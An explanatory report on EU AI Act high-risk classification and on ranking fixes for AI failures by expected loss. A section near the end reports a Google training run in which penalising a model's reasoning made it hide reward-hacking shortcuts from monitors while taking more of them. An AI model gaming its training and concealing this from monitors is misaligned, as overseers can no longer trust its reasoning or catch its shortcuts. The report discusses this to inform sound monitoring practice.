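|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a regulated product or a safety component? | No | No | No |
| Is it within a use listed in Annex III? | Yes, it evaluates candidates | Yes, according to the draft, because it supports recruitment | Yes, according to the draft |
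| Does an exemption fit? | No, its scores influence who gets an interview | Yes, a narrow procedural task | Yes, detecting patterns in past decisions |
| Does it profile people? | Yes, it assesses their suitability | No, it uses the times and needs they state | No, the data are anonymous |
| Result | High-risk | Exempt | Exempt |

The CV ranker stays high-risk even though recruiters can override it. The audit tool would lose its exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics, since that would be profiling.

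In a fourth example, a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, because an unnecessary requirement could exclude people before they apply. The distinction is sensible, but to apply it the provider has to know how recruiters will use the product.

The scheduler shows that sorting by task can exempt a tool that could still cause serious harm. It also handles requests for sign-language interpreters, and if it drops one, a deaf candidate could face an interview they cannot follow. This is an omission, like the AI scribe's missing allergy, and the candidate could lose the job because of it. The exemption would still apply, because the draft allows no separate assessment of risk once a tool meets one of the four conditions. Employers should therefore test exempt tools for failures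 like this one and not treat the exemption as evidence of safety.

### How the list can change

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission considers how widely people use the system, what data it processes, how independently it acts and whether it has already caused harm. It also considers how many people could suffer and how badly, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are and whether the result can be reversed. It then weighs the benefits and the protection that other laws already provide.

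These criteria cover severity and, less directly, occurrence. None covers how likely a failure is to go unnoticed, which matters in recruitment because rejected applicants seldom learn how software scored them. The Act also doesn't say how much weight each criterion should get, so two officials could apply them all and still disagree. The Commission can remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce overall protection.

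The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year, and past harm is one of the criteria for amending it, so incident reports could lead to changes. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, including deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Deployers who identify a serious incident must also inform the provider and the authorities. If several authorities received reports about one kind of employment tool, the Commission could compare them with reports about the other listed uses.

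The feedback will be weakest for uses missing from the list. The Act's reporting duties cover only high-risk systems, apart from a separate duty on makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission will therefore receive many reports about uses it has already listed and will depend on complaints, the press and public databases for the rest. If it compared only the number of reports about each use, the list would appear to be right.

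Some harms also fall outside all eight areas, including those from companion chatbots like the one in the Character.AI case. The Commission could not add such chatbots under Article 7, however many reports it received. The legislature would have to act, as it did over fake nude images. The Digital Omnibus banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also banned systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. This second ban treats a missing safeguard as the provider's failure, which Li and colleagues' taxonomy could not record. The ban would be directly relevant to an app like the one the pupils used in Almendralejo.

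### Whether people classify systems consistently

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, classified 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not to be, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The sample was not random and the law has changed since, but such a wide range suggests that the categories were hard to apply.

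In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) describe an online questionnaire they built to lead users through classification under the Act's final text. At one large company, 78 employees tried it, and the first 11 applied it to their own AI projects while researchers watched. Of the ten who later gave feedback, only half felt confident using the tool without help.

The other 67 used it alone, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions. Nine cited the question about product laws and outside assessment, which can require detailed knowledge of some 20 laws to answer. Users also struggled with the term "safety component", which other EU laws define differently. When asked about banned practices, several considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Only 9 per cent clicked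 for an expert's contact details, although users rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature.

This is good evidence about where people get stuck, but Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure whether two people would classify the same system alike. The MIT tracker's pilot measured agreement on EU risk levels, but with only two experts and ten incidents. A better test would be to have several people classify 50 systems from written descriptions, and to calculate kappa before and after they read the Commission's guidelines.

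Those guidelines are still a draft, published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It had not done so by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point for interpreting it.

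The draft's many examples should help with the difficulties that Schnitzer and colleagues found. But it contains an error, exempting a tool that organises CVs as a "narrow procedural" task while citing the provision for preparatory tasks. The tool is exempt either way, but providers must register which exemption they rely on. If the Commission's own staff can confuse the two, providers may as well, so anyone who later counts exemptions by type should treat the totals with caution.

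### What a formal link would need

The Act connects areas with uses, but providers record the possible failures and harms of each system in their own documents. Comparing thousands of these documents would require everyone to use the same terms. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two vocabularies for this purpose. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) describes uses of AI and their risks, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) lists more specific terms. An ontology defines concepts and the relations between them so that software can search and combine records.

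A linked record for the CV ranker might contain the following entries, which are invented.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Area and task | Employment; ranking applicants |
| Deployer and affected people | An employer; its applicants |
| Failure cause | Training on past hiring decisions that favoured men |
| Failure mode | Lower scores for equally qualified women |
| Harm | Lost job opportunities |
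| Intervention | Compare scores for matched CVs before each release |

An authority with many such records could find every listed use with the same cause of failure, or check which interventions providers rely on for the same failure. A spreadsheet with free-text columns would not allow this, because one company might write "biased data" and another "historical hiring patterns" for the same cause. Golpayegani and colleagues note that most risk taxonomies appear only as text in papers, and that even MIT's large collection is a spreadsheet without formal links.

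Golpayegani and colleagues had to keep their vocabulary in line with the Act through seven versions between 2021 and 2024. They relied partly on international standards because the European standards meant to spell out the Act's requirements were late. They have since added both vocabularies to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared set of terms that already covered EU data protection law. This should make the vocabularies easier for companies to adopt.

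Even with formal links, people would still have to make the hardest judgements, such as whether a score materially influences a hiring decision. Software can check simpler things, such as whether a record contains the word "profiling". Because the records would describe expected failures, estimating failure rates would also require usage and incident data.

### The dispute over breadth

The industry's main complaint is cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. At the upper figure, a CV ranker that screens a million applicants would cost about 4 cents more per applicant, while one that screens a thousand would cost about €40 more for each. A flat cost per system therefore favours large providers, even if the protection is worth having.

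Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, argues that the draft guidelines give Annex III a broader scope than its wording first suggests. In education, for example, the profiling rule would leave almost no exemptions for systems that track learners' progress.

In the Digital Omnibus, the EU legislature accepted part of the industry's case, acknowledging that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also clarified that AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties, but they do not show that the list is too long.

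Rights groups object most to letting providers exempt themselves. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no equivalent of Article 6(3), so every listed use would have been high-risk. In 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations urged legislators to drop the new exemptions, arguing that companies should not decide whether the strictest rules apply to them. Their concern is reasonable, since the provider that benefits from an exemption is also the first to judge whether it applies.

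A provider that considers its system exempt must document its reasons before selling it and enter the system in a public EU database. National authorities can ask for the documents, reclassify the system and impose fines. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed the short public summary of the provider's reasons. Journalists, researchers and applicants will be able to see which exemption a company claims, but not why it believes the exemption applies. The change saves the company very little work, since it still has to write the full assessment.

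Authorities could settle much of this argument by checking a random sample of exemptions each year. If 2 in 100 were wrong, self-exemption would look like a reasonable saving, whereas 30 in 100 would make a strong case for outside review.

The list also has gaps. Number-plate recognition does not use biometric data, so the biometric entries do not cover systems like the one a Kansas police lieutenant used to follow his estranged wife. They also do not cover software that tracks a person by clothing, such as a red scarf. Closing such gaps would add to the cost, so the two sides cannot both get what they want from the same list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were still pressing EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

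### The current timetable

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Annex III duties would have begun to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material made with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
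| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Machinery now follows a separate path. The Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Older systems intended for private customers have no final deadline for meeting the new duties. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a CV ranker in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Companies update AI products often, so many will lose this exemption quickly. But the rule gives providers a reason to postpone a major redesign, even one that would make the ranking fairer.

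## From map to decision: ranking interventions and weighing trade-offs

A failure map shows where AI goes wrong. To choose what to fix, an organisation also needs to know what each fix would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Incident records contain far more about what people did after a failure than about whether those actions helped, so they are a limited guide to which fixes work.

### What people did after AI failed

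Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied the responses described in 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, using one news article per entry. The language model GPT-5-mini listed every action taken or announced after the incident and found at least one in 6,902 articles. A formatting fault lost nine of these, leaving 6,893 entries to classify.

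Popchanovska and colleagues started from MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 types under four headings: governance, technical security, operations and transparency. Because the frameworks describe what organisations should plan to do, the taxonomy omits much of what happens after something goes wrong. The researchers therefore added nine types of response. Two of them, incident investigation and training and support, fitted under MIT's headings. For the other seven, they created four new headings: restrictions on the AI system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial.

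Investigating the incident was the most common response, in 2,250 entries (33 per cent), followed by reporting it, in 2,163 (31 per cent). Courts or police acted in 1,635 (24 per cent). A fifth to a quarter of entries, depending on the database, recorded restrictions on the system, such as switching off a feature. Only 288 entries recorded denial or avoidance, but the true figure is probably higher because companies that stay silent seldom make the news.

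The labels are fairly consistent. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Their kappa was 0.76, and the model's agreement with them was 0.84 and 0.88. Extracting actions from the articles is the weaker step. When a second model checked 375 extracted statements against their sources, 87 per cent were faithful, and most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution. Some labels also describe the wrong event. For example, the entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer is labelled a restriction because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

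Popchanovska and colleagues stress that none of these counts shows that a response worked. An investigation can find the cause of a failure without leading to any change. In all five entries they traced about lawyers who cited invented cases, a court acted, but no article reported that a law firm had changed its procedures. News coverage is also a poor guide to engineering fixes, because companies usually make them in private. If retraining a model prevented more harm than any lawsuit, these data would hardly show it. Popchanovska and colleagues suggest linking responses to later outcomes, such as whether similar incidents recurred, which would be far more useful than counts for choosing a fix.

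### Expected loss

Until such data exist, an organisation has to estimate the value of a fix itself. It can start with the expected loss, which is the average harm that a failure does over a given period:

monthly expected loss = uses per month × failures per use × share not caught × harm per failure

The last three terms correspond to occurrence, detectability and severity in an FMEA, but they are real quantities rather than scores, so multiplying them gives a meaningful result.

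Suppose a company sells a legal research tool, an assistant that drafts clinical notes, and a customer-service chatbot. All the figures are invented, and the cost of each fix is monthly.

| | Invented legal citation | Clinical error | Customer-service drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures per use | 2% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Share not caught | 10% | 20% | 80% |
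| Uncaught failures per month | 20 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Harm per uncaught failure | $5,000 | $200,000 | $5 |
| **Monthly expected loss** | **$100,000** | **$200,000** | **$40,000** |
| Cost of the fix | $20,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of the loss removed | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **Loss avoided** | **$60,000** | **$100,000** | **$20,000** |

The company could rank the three failures in at least five ways.

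| Rank by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | Drift (10,000) | Citations (200) | Clinical errors (5) |
| Harm per failure | Clinical errors ($200,000) | Citations ($5,000) | Drift ($5) |
| Expected loss | Clinical errors ($200,000) | Citations ($100,000) | Drift ($40,000) |
| Loss avoided per dollar spent | Drift ($4) | Citations ($3) | Clinical errors ($1) |
| Loss avoided minus cost | Citations ($40,000) | Drift ($15,000) | Clinical errors ($0) |

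Clinical errors do the most damage in total but rank last on value for money, because the fix is expensive and stops only half of them. Drift is the most common failure and ranks first on value for money, but this is a coincidence. If its fix cost $50,000, it would return only 40 cents per dollar and rank last on value for money, although drift would still be the most common failure.

When money is short, loss avoided per dollar is usually the best guide. With $25,000, the company could fix drift and citations and avoid $80,000 of harm. But the rule can fail when fixes can't be partly funded. With only $20,000, the company would spend $5,000 on drift first, because it has the best ratio, and the remaining $15,000 wouldn't cover citations. That would avoid $20,000 of harm, whereas spending the full $20,000 on citations would avoid $60,000.

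The company should also recalculate after each purchase. The first citation fix reduces the uncaught inventions from 20 to 8 a month. A second fix with the same cost and success rate would then avoid only $24,000, or $1.20 per dollar spent, so the money would be much better spent on drift.

The ranking also depends on the period over which costs and benefits are counted. If the clinical fix required a single payment of $100,000 and the other two still required monthly payments, the clinical fix would avoid $12 of harm per dollar over a year and rank first.

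### When one uncertain figure changes the choice

The harm from an invented citation is hard to estimate. The fine in Mata's case was $5,000, while in another case that Popchanovska and colleagues traced, a California court ordered two firms to pay the other side $31,000. At $31,000 per citation, the expected loss would be $620,000 a month, well above the loss from clinical errors, and the fix would avoid $18.60 in losses for every dollar spent. But courts may never notice many of the citations that lawyers miss, and those may do little damage. If the average loss per citation were $1,000, the $20,000 fix would avoid only $12,000 in losses. The break-even point is about $1,700 per citation, so the company only needs to know whether the average is above or below that.

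Rare, expensive cases can also sharply raise a low average. Air Canada did not let customers claim its bereavement discount once they had flown, but its chatbot told one man that he could. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, or roughly US$600. If one in a hundred of the uncaught customer-service failures cost that much and the rest cost $5, the average would be about $11. The expected loss from drift would more than double, to about $88,000.

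Some people will object to valuing a clinical error at $200,000, because this treats an injury as interchangeable with 40,000 annoying chats. A hospital that shares the objection might limit serious uncaught errors to one every two months, whatever that costs, and rank only the remaining fixes by loss avoided per dollar. The clinical fix would then come first, because it cuts these errors from one a month to one every two months.

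That is a reasonable position, but the hospital would still be paying $200,000 for each error prevented, because the fix costs $100,000 a month and prevents half an error. If it would refuse to pay $5 million, it has a limit, and it may be better to discuss that limit openly. Putting a price on errors can also rank the clinical fix first without any special rule. At $1 million per error, the fix would avoid $5 of harm per dollar spent, more than the other two.

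### When measuring beats fixing

On the company's estimates, the clinical fix only breaks even, and the least certain estimate is the 20 per cent of errors that doctors miss. Suppose that figure is an average of two equally likely possibilities: doctors catch every such error, or they miss 40 per cent.

| | Doctors catch every error | Doctors miss 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by the fix | $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
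| Gain after paying for the fix | −$100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Gain if the company measures first | $0 (does not buy) | $100,000 (buys) | $50,000 |

Knowing the answer is worth $50,000 a month on average, because the company would buy the fix only where it works. If finding out cost $5,000, the net gain would be $45,000 in the first month the company could act on the answer. That is more than the $40,000 net gain from the citation fix, the best of the three. The company could also do both.

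The company could find out quickly by inserting 50 known errors into draft notes, with the doctors' general agreement, and counting how many they corrected before signing. Waiting for natural errors would be slower, because there are only five in every 1,000 notes. Software would have to remove any inserted errors the doctors missed before the notes reached patients' records. Doctors who missed 40 per cent would leave about 20 of the 50, so even this small test would clearly distinguish between the two possibilities. However, doctors might read more carefully during a test, so a good result would be less reliable than a bad one.

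Measurement is worth little if no plausible result would change the decision. If each invented citation causes $5,000 of harm, the citation fix pays for itself as long as the tool invents a citation in at least 0.67 per cent of searches. If the company is confident that the rate lies between 1 and 3 per cent, it should stop measuring and buy the fix. A cheap fix that is easy to reverse also needs less evidence than an expensive one.

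### When one fix makes another failure worse

In practice, a fix can move harm from one failure to another, or hide it. So far, we have assumed that each fix reduces one failure and doesn't affect the others.

#### Guessing and declining to answer

A language model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. Training it to guess less reduces false information but usually leaves more questions unanswered. AA-Omniscience, a test in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, measures how often models guess. To calculate its "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and finds the share on which it guessed instead of declining.

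Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's overall score gives credit for restraint, since its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher score partly to fewer hallucinations.

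A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many false answers, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. A model that gets 95 questions out of 100 right and answers 59 per cent of the rest falsely gives about three false answers. One that gets 40 right and answers 11 per cent of the rest falsely gives about seven.

Which behaviour is better depends on the task. Suppose model A knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses at the 59 per cent rate, while model B knows 50 and guesses at the 4 per cent rate. The guessing rates are real, but the numbers of known answers are invented.

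| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
| False answers | 24 | 2 |
| Declined | 16 | 48 |
| Cost in legal research | $12,320 | $1,960 |
| Cost in customer service | $192 | $296 |

The legal row assumes that lawyers miss one in ten false answers and that each missed error costs $5,000, so a false answer costs $500 on average. It also assumes that a declined question costs $20 of a lawyer's time. The customer-service row assumes $4 for a false answer and $6 for passing the customer to a member of staff. Model B is much better for the law firm but worse for the shop. B is the better choice when a false answer costs more than about one and a half times as much as a declined one. A company that uses one model for both products should therefore look for a setting that makes the model more cautious in legal research, rather than pick the model with the lowest hallucination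 rate for everything.

#### Penalising what a model admits

A fix can also make a failure harder to see. Models in training sometimes earn high scores through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, and the shortcut is visible in many models' written reasoning. In one small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts affect that reasoning.

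Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training in which the model's reasoning was exposed to a penalty, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

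Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have wrongly recorded a large improvement, judging by the expected-loss formula. If monitors caught only the shortcuts that a model mentioned, the share they missed more than tripled. Shortcuts would have had to become about 69 per cent rarer to keep the number of missed ones the same. If they instead became 26 per cent more common, as the solutions suggest, the number missed roughly quadrupled.

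*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, a hospital that disciplined doctors for reporting AI errors would soon have fewer reports, but no reason to think it had fewer errors. Judging whether a fix worked requires a measure that the fix can't directly influence, such as an inspection of the finished code or a random check of signed notes.

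#### Adding a human check

Human review of AI output is one of the most common remedies in this field, but reviewers can miss the model's errors. The technology news site CNET told readers that a human editor fact-checked its AI-written articles before publication. According to the reports that Popchanovska and colleagues traced, it later issued corrections to more than half of them. Some articles also reused other publishers' phrasing without credit, which fact-checking would not necessarily reveal. CNET's parent company paused the articles.

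The editors may have caught many other errors. But because CNET relied on their check, it needed to fix both the model's false statements and the editors' failure to catch them. A better model might not have helped as much as expected. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's articles contain an error and editors miss one in ten of these. One article in 100 then goes out with an error. If a new model makes errors in only 2 per cent of articles, but editors grow used to clean copy and miss half of them, one article in 100 still goes out with an error. The radiotherapy team in Houston also worried about users skipping checks.

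The cost of human checking is also easy to overlook. Having a person spend one minute on each of the 100,000 customer-service chats in the earlier example, at $30 an hour, would cost $50,000 a month, more than the total expected loss from drift. Checking a random sample would cost far less and could detect changes in the failure rate. Checking everything makes more sense for legal citations, where a false one can cost thousands of dollars.

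### Who should choose

The calculations so far count a dollar of harm equally whoever suffers it, but a company's own accounts include only the harm it pays for. Suppose its contracts make it pay $10,000 of the $200,000 harm from each clinical error, and the patient and the hospital bear the rest. The $100,000 fix would then save the company $5,000 a month, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it, even if the hospital and its patients would gladly pay for it themselves. Saeri and colleagues' panel described the same gap between those exposed to harm and those responsible for preventing it.

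One answer is to make whoever controls the system pay for the harm it causes. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, which gives other companies a reason to include customers' losses in their calculations. Similarly, courts in the California and Utah citation cases made lawyers pay the other side's costs. A company that expects to pay can then choose its own fix, which makes sense because it knows its products best.

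Liability works less well when victims don't know that AI harmed them, can't prove it or can't afford to complain. A patient may never learn that a note omitted an allergy, and few customers would go to a tribunal over C$812. In these cases, somebody other than the seller should set the acceptable level of harm in advance. A regulator can do this for a whole industry, and a hospital can do it in a contract.

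The people setting the limit on failures should include some who would suffer from them and some who would lose out if the money went to preventing them. If patients made the choice alone and bore none of the cost, they could reasonably ask for every possible safeguard, but a clinic that spent $100,000 a month checking notes might have to see fewer patients. For the clinical assistant, a hospital committee that included patients and doctors could set a maximum rate of uncaught errors and insert errors deliberately to test whether the limit was being met. The company would decide how to meet the limit and what to charge. If the price were too high, the hospital could restrict the assistant to appointments where an error would do less harm.
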